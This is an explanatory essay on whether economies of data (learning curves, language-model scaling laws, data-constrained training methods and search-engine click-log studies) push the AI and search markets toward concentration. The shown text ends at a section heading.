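# Do Returns to Pooled Data Force Power over AI to Concentrate?

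## The argument that the largest data pool wins

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems today use machine learning. Engineers collect examples rather than write rules by hand, and a program adjusts itself until it reproduces the patterns in those examples. More examples usually make the system more accurate. Many commentators conclude from this that whoever owns the most data will build the best AI, win the most customers, collect still more data from them and end up in control of the technology.

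The Economist's *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017) popularized the idea, describing Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft as dealers in "the oil of the digital era". Newer versions concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* argues that large developers have cost advantages that may concentrate this market further, and discusses how such concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. It examines data as only one input, alongside computing power and talent.

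### How a model learns from data

A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running examples (the training data) through the model and gradually changing the parameters so that its answers get closer to the right ones. Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, gives the example of photographs with labels such as "cat" or "beach", from which a model learns to label new photographs. Collections of labelled photographs vary greatly in size. OpenImages has about 9.5 million, while the Stanford dog collection has 20,580, covering 120 breeds.

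Developers judge a trained model by its error, which is the number of examples it gets wrong among those they kept out of training. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, so its error measures how little probability it gave to the fragment that actually followed. The learning curve shows how error changes with the amount of training data.

Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each fragment of an enormous body of text from the fragments before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is simply the next fragment. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into a useful assistant, using replies written by experts, people's ratings of competing replies, and problems with checkable solutions. The two stages raise different questions of ownership, because any firm can copy much of the public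 web, while a company's conversations with its users stay on its own servers.

### Five claims in a chain

The argument for the largest pool needs five claims:

1. More data give a better model.
2. A better model wins customers.
3. Customers bring more data.
4. Rivals cannot obtain equivalent data.
5. Nothing short of a central pool, meaning a dataset gathered in one place under one controller, does as well.

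Claims 1 to 3 form the data feedback loop. Google's start in speech recognition is a simple example. According to Varian, the company had no expertise and no data, so it hired experts and launched a voice-operated telephone directory. When a caller asked for a pizzeria on a certain street, the system offered a number, and the caller's next action showed whether it had recognized the request correctly. Google used millions of these requests as training data. The example is also some evidence against claim 4, because Google started without data and collected it by offering a service. However, a company with Google's audience can do that far more easily than a start-up can.

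The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) adopted a longer version of the loop in its decision on remedies in the government's monopoly case against Google. In this version, user data improve search results, and better results attract more users and increase the earnings from each. That draws advertisers, whose spending pays for investment and for the contracts that bring in more users. Much of this loop depends on money, so even if the data from one more search query barely improved Google's results, the revenue from it could still help pay for the next distribution contract.

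Data force concentration only if all five claims hold. If extra records stop improving the model, a rival with a smaller pool catches up. Even if they do improve it, customers may care more about price or habit than about a slight edge in accuracy. A lead does not reinforce itself if customers' use yields nothing worth training on, and it does not last if rivals can buy, collect or generate equivalent data. Claim 5, which is easy to overlook, fails if many data holders can train a shared model while each keeps its own records, an approach known as federated learning. Even a need for vast amounts of data would then not require a single owner.

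If any claim in this chain fails, that shows only that data alone do not determine whether a market concentrates. The market can still concentrate for reasons that have little to do with data, such as the cost of computing power. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia attributed part of Google's dominance to good engineers and shrewd decisions, and part to Microsoft's late arrival on mobile phones. The following sections test the claims one at a time.

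### Why exclusive data are a legal and commercial fact

Unlike oil, data is not used up when someone uses it, so any number of firms can train on the same million photographs at once. Economists call such goods non-rival. Jones and Tonetti (2019) built a model of a whole economy around this property in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. One of their examples is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Each hospital network could train a program on only its own patients' images, or competing developers could all train on images from every patient in the country. The second arrangement produces better programs and is technically possible.

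So when one firm has data that others lack, something must be keeping the others from using it, and often that is secrecy. According to Jones and Tonetti, ideas spread as engineers change jobs, but a company can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who accesses it. Similarly, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) point out in *Competing with Big Data* that hiring away the leader's programmers does not give a rival the leader's user records.

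Firms can also use contracts to keep data from rivals. Copyright offers limited protection because in the United States, as Varian notes, it does not cover raw data such as the listings in a telephone directory, so firms that license data ban resale in their contracts. Contracts can also cut rivals off from the people who produce the data. Google's agreements with Apple, phone makers and browser developers covered the entry points for about half of all U.S. search queries, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google gathers as many queries and clicks in 13 months as Microsoft does in 17.5 years. The court did not attribute the whole gap to the agreements, because many people seek out Google on their own.

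A firm can sell its data and still use them, but Jones and Tonetti argue that it may hold back because buyers could use the data to displace it. In their baseline example, a firm that sells all its data can expect to keep its market for only five years. They assumed this figure rather than measuring it, but the motive is plausible. In the model, it leads firms to hoard data that would be worth more to society if widely used.

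Not every holder behaves this way. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) collected publicly reported deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most licences for AI training data are non-exclusive, with buyers paying extra for exclusivity. A publisher does not compete with an AI developer the way one search engine competes with another, so it has less to fear from selling the same archive several times. Claim 4 may hold for records of user behaviour but not for licensed text.

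### Marginal returns, returns to scale and economies of scope

Much of the dispute is muddled because people use "returns" for three different things.

The marginal return to data is the improvement from adding one more unit to the data already held. It usually diminishes as the amount of data grows. DisCo's *Does Dog Dataset Decide Data Dominance Debate?*, a post on a technology-industry association's blog, illustrates this with opinion polls, where one more respondent adds a lot to a poll of five and almost nothing to a poll of 100,000. In a simple random sample, going from 50,000 respondents to 100,000 narrows the usual margin of error from about 0.44 percentage points to 0.31. The pattern in image recognition is broadly similar. The average of the fits that Jones and Tonetti computed implies that doubling the number of training images cuts the error by 5 to 6 percent.

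It is tempting to conclude that large pools confer no lasting advantage. Two invented firms show why that does not follow:

- Firm A trains on 100 million records and errs in 5.0 percent of cases.
- Firm B trains on 50 million records and errs in 5.3 percent of cases.

Firm A's second 50 million records raised its product's accuracy by only three-tenths of a point. But if the two products cost the same and every customer picks the more accurate one, firm A takes the entire market. The outcome depends on how customers respond to a small difference in accuracy, which a learning curve doesn't measure.

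Returns to scale concern the whole firm. They describe how output changes when all inputs (data, computing power, staff) grow in the same proportion. Jones and Tonetti use a simple formula with two inputs:

output = D^η × L

Here D is the amount of data, L is labour, and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much data matter. With the benchmark η of 0.06, doubling the data alone raises output by about 4 percent. The next 4 percent requires doubling the data again, so the marginal return diminishes steeply. Doubling both data and labour, however, multiplies output by about 2.08, so the firm has increasing returns to scale even though its marginal returns to data diminish. The increasing returns again come from non-rivalry, because once a firm has trained driving software, the same software can run in one car or in a million.

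The benchmark is a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti derive it from what they call a "casual guess" that data account for no more than 5 percent of the economy's income, and they also try 0.03 and 0.12 in its place.

Increasing returns to scale do not guarantee a monopoly either. In the same model, firms stay at a finite size as long as η is below 1/σ, where σ (sigma) measures how readily customers swap one firm's product for another's. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 4, so the threshold is 0.25, far above the η of 0.06, and many firms coexist. At that η, the condition would fail only if σ exceeded about 17, meaning that customers treated the products as nearly interchangeable. Firms A and B above are the extreme case of this.

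Even specialists use these terms interchangeably. Varian writes that data typically show "decreasing returns to scale", but his evidence is a curve of accuracy against the number of dog photographs, which shows marginal returns. It doesn't show what happens when a firm increases its data, computers and staff together.

Economies of scope in data are the gains from combining different kinds of data about the same people or things, rather than from adding more records of one kind. A hospital that links scans to blood tests and later outcomes may learn things that ten times as many scans would not reveal. In *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, Colla Rizzi (2025) models the number of records and the number of features separately. Extra records bring diminishing returns in this model. Extra features can be worth more together than separately, but those gains eventually level off too.

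The benefits of combining different kinds of data can either increase or limit concentration. A company that runs a search engine, a map service and a phone system can combine what it learns from each, which gives it an advantage over a rival with a single product. But a small holder of an unusual kind of data may have what the largest pool is missing, which gives it something to bargain with.

### Where the economists disagree

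One camp holds that returns to data are modest and that other inputs matter more. Its best-known member, Hal Varian, was Google's chief economist when he wrote his chapter, so he had a stake in the question. Besides the dog photographs, Varian cites the ImageNet competition, in which teams compete to label pictures. Winning error rates fell over several years although the number of training pictures never changed, so the progress must have come from algorithms, hardware and expertise. This is good evidence that those inputs matter but weaker evidence that data do not, because a contest with a fixed dataset cannot show what a larger one would have added.

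Varian also objects to the phrase "data network effects". A telephone becomes more useful to its owner more or less automatically as other people get telephones, but data improve a product only after a firm invests in people who can analyse them. Varian therefore classes the effect as learning by doing, the way manufacturers improve with practice.

Lambrecht and Tucker reach a similar view in *Can Big Data Protect A Firm From Competition?* (2017), using management theory. In that theory, a resource gives one firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace. They judge that large datasets generally don't meet all these conditions, partly because data is non-rival, so several firms can hold equivalent information. They also point to entrants that succeeded against data-rich incumbents with a simple insight into what customers wanted.

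The other camp thinks some markets naturally tend toward monopoly. Prüfer and Schottmüller define data-driven markets as those where the information about users that a firm gains by serving them makes further improvements in quality cheaper. In their model, almost any initial gap in quality leads to one firm dominating, after which both firms have little reason to innovate. They reject the comparison with learning by doing, because a manufacturer's cost savings from practice eventually run out, which lets a follower catch up. They assume that quality in data-driven markets has no upper limit, which a sceptic could reasonably question.

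The two camps disagree less about diminishing marginal returns than their rhetoric suggests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that returns to user data diminish, but still ruled that data mattered, because nobody had established where the decline begins and because data keep some value beyond that point. Jones and Tonetti add that firms keep developing algorithms that make better use of large datasets, which can postpone the decline.

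The feedback loop can also help a firm that is behind. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that a poorly resourced entrant can learn from its active users and overtake a richer competitor, provided it can first get a working product to them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals can get similar data. Lambrecht and Tucker doubt that data protect incumbents, largely because they expect that rivals can. Prüfer and Schottmüller expect monopoly on the assumption that rivals cannot. When they change their model so that competitors must share user information, the mechanism that tips the market disappears.

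## How error falls as a dataset grows

The argument starts with the claim that more data give a better model. Statisticians worked out the simplest case, where the "model" is a single average, long before machine learning.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its patients get a certain side effect, and the true share is 20 percent. Each record is a yes (1) or a no (0), so its typical error as an estimate of the true share (the standard deviation, σ) is 0.4. If the records are independent, their errors partly cancel when averaged. Each record has variance σ², and the variances add, so the sum of n records has variance nσ². The average is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of this, σ/√n.

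With 1,000 records, the hospital's estimate is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points. If ten similar hospitals pool their records, the error drops to 0.4 points, or 32 percent of what each hospital had alone. A hospital needs four times the records to halve its error.

Most learning problems are harder, because a model has to learn a great many patterns, some of them rare, instead of one number. Over a wide range, though, error still tends to follow a regular curve called a power law:

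error = floor + B / D^β

D is the amount of data. The floor is the error that no amount of data removes, for example because two doctors would label the same scan differently. B sets the size of the error that more data can reduce, and β (beta) sets how fast that error shrinks as D grows. For the hospital's average, the floor is zero and β is 0.5.

Suppose ten holders have equal amounts of the same kind of data. Pooling multiplies D by ten, so the data-dependent error falls to 10^−β times the error each holder would have alone, whatever B is. To halve that error, a holder needs 2^(1/β) times as much data. In the table, 0.28 and 0.37 are published estimates of β for language models.

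| β | Error left when all ten pool | Removed by the second holder | Removed by the tenth holder | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 52% | 18 points | 1.6 points | 12 times |
| 0.37 | 43% | 23 points | 1.7 points | 6.5 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 29 points | 1.7 points | 4 times |

The marginal return to data drops quickly in every row. With β at 0.37, five of the ten holders can pool their data without the others and still cut the error to 55 percent of a single holder's, so they have little reason to pay much for a tenth member. The curve is far flatter when β is about 0.08, as in the image-recognition fits mentioned earlier, where doubling the data cut the error by 5 to 6 percent. Ten holders pooling their data would then still have 83 percent of a single holder's error, and halving it would take thousands of times as much data.

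Returns diminish at every point on a power-law curve, so the blog note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses "diminishing returns" only for results that are worse than the known power law predicts.

### The scaling law for language models

A language model's error depends on its size as well as its data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (fragments of text). They summarized the results in a scaling law with one term for model size and another for data, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. They reported an exponent of 0.28 for the data term.

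The printed formula turned out not to fit the team's own results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading positions and colours off a published chart. One warning sign was a confidence interval about 50 times narrower than theirs. By the 1/√n rule, that much precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The corrected law is:

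loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The data exponent has a standard error of 0.02.

Suppose each of the ten holders has 140 billion tokens and trains a model the size of Chinchilla. The data term is 0.175 for a lone holder and 0.075 for the pool, which is 43 percent as large, as the table shows. The floor and the model-size term are the same for both, so the total loss falls only from 2.07 to 1.97. Pooling therefore removes more than half of the error that data can remove but only about 5 percent of the total loss, and someone arguing about the power of data can truthfully cite either figure.

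Later studies have kept the general shape but questioned the details. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested the formula on Chinchilla runs that had not been used to fit it. More flexible statistical methods predicted those runs better, and an exponent that varies with model size was more accurate than a fixed one.

A more important problem for the concentration argument is that the formula adds separate model-size and data terms, so extra data lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on limited text and found that the penalty for having less data grew with model size. *Skaling* (2026) also links the two terms. On one large set of runs, its law predicted results for larger datasets with less than half the error of the Chinchilla formula, although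 the advantage nearly vanished at the farthest extrapolations. If larger models also gain more from extra data at the frontier, the same text is worth more to a firm that can afford a bigger model.

### Where the smooth curve fails

The power law breaks down for very small datasets. As D approaches zero, B/D^β grows without limit, whereas a real model's loss levels off near that of an uninformed guess. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a formula that caps the loss at this level. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) leaves out the Chinchilla runs with the least data because they had not yet reached the power law. When loss is capped, the first few doublings of data reduce it only slightly and the next ones reduce it more. After that, returns diminish as the power law predicts.

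A product can also have an error threshold it must meet before it is useful. If nobody will buy it until its data-dependent error falls to half of what a lone holder can achieve, four holders must pool their data when β is 0.5, and seven when β is 0.37. When β is 0.28, even all ten fall short. Below the threshold, another member's data add nothing anyone can sell, until one more member makes the product viable. Market returns therefore increase at first, even though each new member reduces error by less than the last. A firm whose own data already meet the threshold could face rivals who are all below it.

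The ten-holder example also assumes that no two holders have any records in common. If half of each holder's records are common to all ten, the pool has only 5.5 times as much distinct data as one member. With β at 0.37, pooling then leaves 53 percent of the error instead of 43 percent. Training on the duplicates has roughly the same effect as making extra passes over the same records, which any holder can do alone.

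Data from another source can reduce error more or less than the same amount of additional data from the original source. Another hospital's scans help less if its machines or patients are different, and they may mislead a model meant for local use. But they may help more if they show conditions that the first hospital never sees. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas therefore argue that the value of data depends on what the buyer already holds and combines it with. A curve fitted to random samples from one source is of little use for predicting how much another source's data would help.

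Whether low-quality data does harm depends on the model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added junk to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The junk was either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Shuffled pages hurt a model with 15 million parameters in every proportion tested. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much junk as real text. In that mix, it had not caught up when training ended. The researchers warn that false text written to look like good text could still do damage, but they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

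A large pool of data keeps its advantage longest on rare cases, and the standard commercial example is rare search queries. A holder with a million records has about 10,000 examples of a pattern that occurs once in a hundred records, and more would teach the model little. If a pattern occurs once in a million records, the same holder has a 37 percent chance of having no examples. Ten such holders pooling their records would have ten examples on average and almost certainly at least one.

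In language, the context is often rare rather than the word to be predicted. Xu and colleagues found that where an improved training method helped their largest model most, the correct next token was often a common one, such as "and" or a comma, that followed a rare name, a foreign phrase or messy web text.

### When data are scarce but computing power is not

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computing power that developers use for pretraining quadruples each year. This gap has prompted much research into how far extra computation can replace extra text. That research bears on whether one of the ten holders could buy more chips and do without the other nine.

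The obvious method is to train on the same text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly by comparing training on repeated text with training on fresh text. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes when training was short relative to the model's size, and after about ten when it was long. If a lone holder makes five passes and the four repeats average half the value of new text, it gets the benefit of three times its data, which would leave 67 percent of its data-dependent error at a β of 0.37.

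Beyond some point, more passes over the same text make the model worse, because it starts memorizing the text. Larger models reach that point sooner. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this effect to the Chinchilla formula, and the fitted penalty grows faster than the number of repeats.

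The effect of repeating data also depends on the type of text and the type of model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found clear losses when repeats replaced new text in code, medicine and Wikipedia. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfitted to repeated data more than ordinary models did. Many leading models have this design, but most of the experiments here do not use it, which is a reason for caution in applying their results to leading models.

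Regularization means any change to training that discourages memorization. The usual method is weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the customary amount. With that much weight decay, models trained on a fixed 200 million tokens kept improving as they got bigger, where previously they had got worse. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their repetition penalty by about 70 percent. Xu and colleagues added training on copies of the text with random words blanked out.

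Several minor training settings also matter. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) updated the model after smaller batches of text than usual and cut the documents into new sequences for each pass. With these changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes over a billion tokens.

Ensembling means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions, so that their mistakes partly cancel. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier recipes for 100 million tokens soon reached their best result and then got worse as computing power increased. Adjusting the settings to the size of each run and adding ensemble members restored steady gains and cut the loss from 3.35 to under 3.20. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) save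 many versions of a model during a few long training runs, train each new version partly on the previous one's predictions, and then learn how much weight to give each version.

These studies express their gains as the amount of data that a baseline method would have needed for the same loss:

| Method | Distinct tokens | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.1 times (2.3 by extrapolation) |
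| Stronger weight decay and five models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75 times (5.2 by extrapolation to unlimited models) |
| Blanked-out words, added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million | about 1.3 times |
| Tuned repetition (Min) | 1 billion | 6 to 8 times, compared with one pass in batches of the same size |
| Many saved versions of a model (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 12.9 times |

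These numbers have different baselines, so ranking them or multiplying them together would be misleading. Still, the last one suggests that a single data holder could match a pool of ten.

Better training could let a lone holder catch up with a pool that kept training in the old way, but the pool can use the same methods. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to three increasingly sophisticated training recipes and got data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all of them, which suggests that better training multiplies everyone's data by a roughly constant factor. Pooling ten holders' data would then still reduce the data-dependent error to about 58 percent of what each holder has alone with the same recipe. The 5.2-fold gain would shrink the absolute gap by about a third but not close it. The lone holder catches up only if the pool lacks the computing power to train on ten times as much text with the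 same recipe.

That could happen, because the amount of computation needed becomes very large. Min extrapolated that, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, the best recipe would need about 214 passes over the data and more than 22 years on roughly 6,000 specialized chips. Min calls the estimate illustrative because the largest dataset in the experiments had 3 billion tokens. All the multiples in the table likewise come from scales far below frontier training, so they are good evidence about small data holders but weak evidence about the largest developers.

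Filtering is a different kind of substitute, because it trades quantity for quality. It works well when computing power is limited. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that well-filtered text repeated several times can beat a larger, poorer dataset seen once. Mohri and colleagues got the opposite result when they removed the limit on computation. They compared their web sample with five filtered versions that kept 2 to 50 percent of the text. Given enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best when they learned from the unfiltered sample.

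The two findings are compatible, since a model trained on only part of the web should be trained on the best part. For the full 240-trillion-token archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without filtering might become the best choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, well over a million times what Chinchilla needed. For now, careful filtering can make up for some missing data, but the experiments suggest that this advantage will fade as computing power grows and that the volume of data will matter more.

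### From prediction error to usefulness

All of these curves measure how well a model predicts text, but people buy models for the tasks they can do. Some of the gains carry over to practical tests. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model that used 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent, but the single model kept older settings, which probably explains part of the result.

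However, pretraining loss is only loosely linked to task performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how the two change together and found that a simple linear law fit closely in only 39 percent of cases. Min reports that one training method ended with a higher loss than another (3.128 against 3.091) but did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages (45.8 percent against 40.7).

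Loss is a better guide to capability when every model trains on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss then tracks capability even when models differ in size and design. Pooling changes the data, so this evidence doesn't cover a comparison between a model trained on one holder's data and a model trained on the pool. The pooled model might have only slightly lower loss and still be the only one of the two that can handle a rare disease or a minor language.

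Loss curves and pass rates don't measure economic value, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that research on scaling still lacks a way to translate its technical measures into prices or marginal products. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once projected that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift its pass rate on programming problems from about 65 to 75 percent, and that $1 billion would lift it to only 80 percent. Actual results had already beaten those figures when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. CSET's more lasting point is that a small improvement may "unlock" a valuable capability.

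## Web search: what more queries and clicks are worth

Web search offers the best evidence on the first two claims in the chain, because researchers have measured both how much the product improves with more data and how many users a better product attracts.

A search engine combines an index of web pages, an algorithm that ranks them and a log of what earlier users typed and clicked. If most people who searched for "college savings plan" chose the same page, the engine can put that page first for the next person. A rival can crawl the same web but has no access to the leading engine's log.

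The two strongest studies of these logs' value seem to disagree. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) concludes that small search engines need more data on rare queries to compete. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that giving Bing all of Google's click data would barely change market shares.

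### One algorithm with different amounts of data

Google may beat a small rival because it has more data or a better algorithm, and simply comparing the two search engines cannot separate these causes. Klein and colleagues addressed this problem with help from Cliqz, a privacy-oriented search engine in Munich. In April 2020, days before it closed, Cliqz ran its algorithm on cut-down versions of its own click log.

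The test queries came from browser software that recorded German users' searches anonymously, whichever search engine they used. Cliqz ranked one week's queries by frequency, divided them into five buckets and drew 1,000 from each. The top bucket held the most common 0.2 percent of distinct queries, and the bottom one the least common 75 percent.

Cliqz then produced results for every query at 12 levels of data, from 0.1 percent of its click log to 100 percent. To imitate having half the data, it halved every click count and rounded down, so a page with one click was left with none. The index and the algorithm stayed the same.

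Two research assistants and 563 online workers rated the results for 493 of these queries at five of the 12 levels, along with Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced them. They scored the top five results from 1 ("completely dissatisfied, as if no results") to 7 ("completely satisfied"). The ratings in the table come from the supplementary materials to *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* The two "gain" columns show how much Cliqz's average rating rose as it got more of its own data.

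| Queries, by popularity | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Gain from 20% to 100% of data | Gain from 50% to 100% of data | Cliqz, all data | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.05 | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 0.35 | 0.13 | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
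| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that results for the three more popular buckets stop improving at about 20 percent of Cliqz's data, though in the table the second and third appear to level off closer to 50 percent. Either way, going from half the data to all of it barely improved results for popular queries, while results for the rarest queries were still improving at the full dataset.

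The two rare-query buckets make up 74 percent of traffic. Weighting the ratings by traffic puts Google about 0.75 points ahead of Cliqz, and rare queries account for more than 90 percent of that lead. Google's lead over Bing, calculated the same way, is less than 0.2 points.

The researchers also checked how often Cliqz's top five results matched Google's, this time at all 12 levels, and found the same pattern. For the most popular queries, the overlap levelled off at about 65 percent. People still liked both engines' results about equally, so many queries evidently have more than one good set of answers.

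Part of the measured benefit comes from returning any results at all. With 1 percent of its data, Cliqz returned an empty page for 250 of the 493 queries, compared with 16 with all of it. Klein and colleagues reasonably gave empty pages the lowest score. When they kept only the queries that got results at every data level, which are probably easier, the curves were flatter and Google's lead on the rarest queries fell from 1.0 points to about 0.5.

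Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because an engine that really had less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm and noisier click counts. But for rare queries, the experiment may exaggerate how steeply quality was still rising, because of its rounding rule. Rounding down deletes all the pages that had a single click, whereas a random half of the log would keep about half of them.

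The experiment also only took data away from Cliqz. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether Cliqz could have matched Google with Google's data. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the model described earlier in which data-driven markets tip toward monopoly, and the German Ministry of Finance funded the work.

### How fast a large engine learns a new query

Nobody has run the Cliqz experiment on Google or Bing. Researchers have instead watched what happens as a new query gathers searches. They have to follow the same queries over time, rather than compare popular queries with rare ones, because popular queries are often easier. For example, even an engine with little data can satisfy someone who types "facebook.com".

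For *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), He, Kannan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, analyzed browsing logs covering two large search engines. Across all queries, those with more past clicks had click-through rates (the share of searches that lead to a click) as much as 20 percentage points higher. But when they followed several thousand new queries on each engine through roughly their first 1,000 clicks, click-through rates rose by only 2 to 3 points. About 98 percent of clicks on one engine went to pages it had already found, so the gain came mainly from better ranking.

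He and colleagues warn against dismissing 2 or 3 percentage points as trivial. Both engines had click-through rates of around 70 percent on rare queries. If a new entrant could reach 60 percent without any click history, competitors would differ by at most 10 points, and 3 points would be nearly a third of that range.

Allcott and colleagues did a similar analysis with Bing's internal logs. They took 43,991 search terms that nobody had typed into Bing for a year and followed them through the next year, up to January 2023. They measured quality by how often people clicked the top result.

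Click rates also change for reasons unrelated to the search engine. The first people to search for a news event want the story, while later ones may only want to check a date, which they can do without clicking. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came with a change in the top-ranked page. This assumes that extra data help only by improving the ranking.

The curve they fitted is:

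click-through rate = 0.1811 + 0.0056 × (n^0.0542 − 1) / 0.0542

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query. Because the exponent is close to zero, the curve is nearly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of n adds a similar amount, roughly half a percentage point. The formula gives these values:

| Earlier searches for the query | Click-through rate on the top result |
|---|---|
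| 10 | 19.5% |
| 100 | 21.0% |
| 1,000 | 22.8% |
| 10,000 | 24.8% |

The marginal return to data falls steeply. It takes 90 more searches to gain the first 1.5 points in the table and 9,000 more to gain the last 2. But the curve never becomes flat, so more data always help.

According to this curve, Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5 percent to 24.8 percent. This prediction comes from multiplying every query's search count by the same factor, which helps common and rare queries by similar amounts because the curve is nearly logarithmic. If every query instead gained 1,000 searches, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the average would rise to 25.0 percent, mostly because results for rare queries would improve. Rare queries matter to Bing because 38.7 percent of its searches were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times in a year.

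The 24.8 percent figure assumes Google has 4.28 times as much data as Bing. The court's comparison of how fast Google and Microsoft gather queries and clicks implies a ratio of about 16. With that ratio, the same formula predicts a click-through rate of about 26.1 percent, so the gain doubles but is still modest.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work "more speculative than the rest of our findings". They estimated the curve only from new queries, which may not be typical, and extended it to queries far more popular than most in the sample.

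Search engines can also learn about one query from similar ones. In a set of 1.1 billion rare queries, He and colleagues found only about a tenth as many distinct intentions when they grouped queries that led people to the same pages. With more data overall, they could link more rare queries to common ones, so even searches for other things can help with a rare query. But when Allcott and colleagues allowed for this kind of learning, their prediction for Bing rose only from 24.8 to 25.0 percent, because few queries were similar enough to another.

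Using data from Yahoo, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that a search engine learns faster from its users as a group when it has more data on each of them. Neither the Cliqz ratings nor the Bing curve measures this economy of scope, so both could understate the leader's advantage. But Klein and colleagues cite German evidence that Google rarely personalizes its results, so the effect may be small in practice.

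### What happens when a rival loses the leader's data

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, tested the value of a leading search engine's data through an experiment in China. They worked with a technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company ranked its own suggestions together with those it got through an interface run by the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the search engine's suggestions from a randomly chosen part of a group of more than 2.3 million users.

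Without the leader's suggestions, the click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent change in clicks on suggestions changes clicks on the top search result by 1.85 percent, which implies that clicks on the top result would fall by a little under 1 percent.

The loss also shrank over time, from 8.1–9 percent in the first three weeks to 3.6–4.5 percent in the last few. It was smaller for queries on which the company had collected more searches of its own, which suggests that its own data were gradually replacing the leader's. A rival that keeps its users can therefore make up some of its disadvantage by serving them. But this company had about 100 million monthly users to learn from, which a start-up would not have.

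*The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (2023), an earlier draft by the same researchers, reported losses on both mainstream and niche topics, whereas Cliqz needed data mostly for rare queries. One possible reason is that the Chinese company lost finished suggestions rather than raw click records. The 4.6 percent therefore includes the value of the leader's algorithm as well as its data.

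### Whether better results win users

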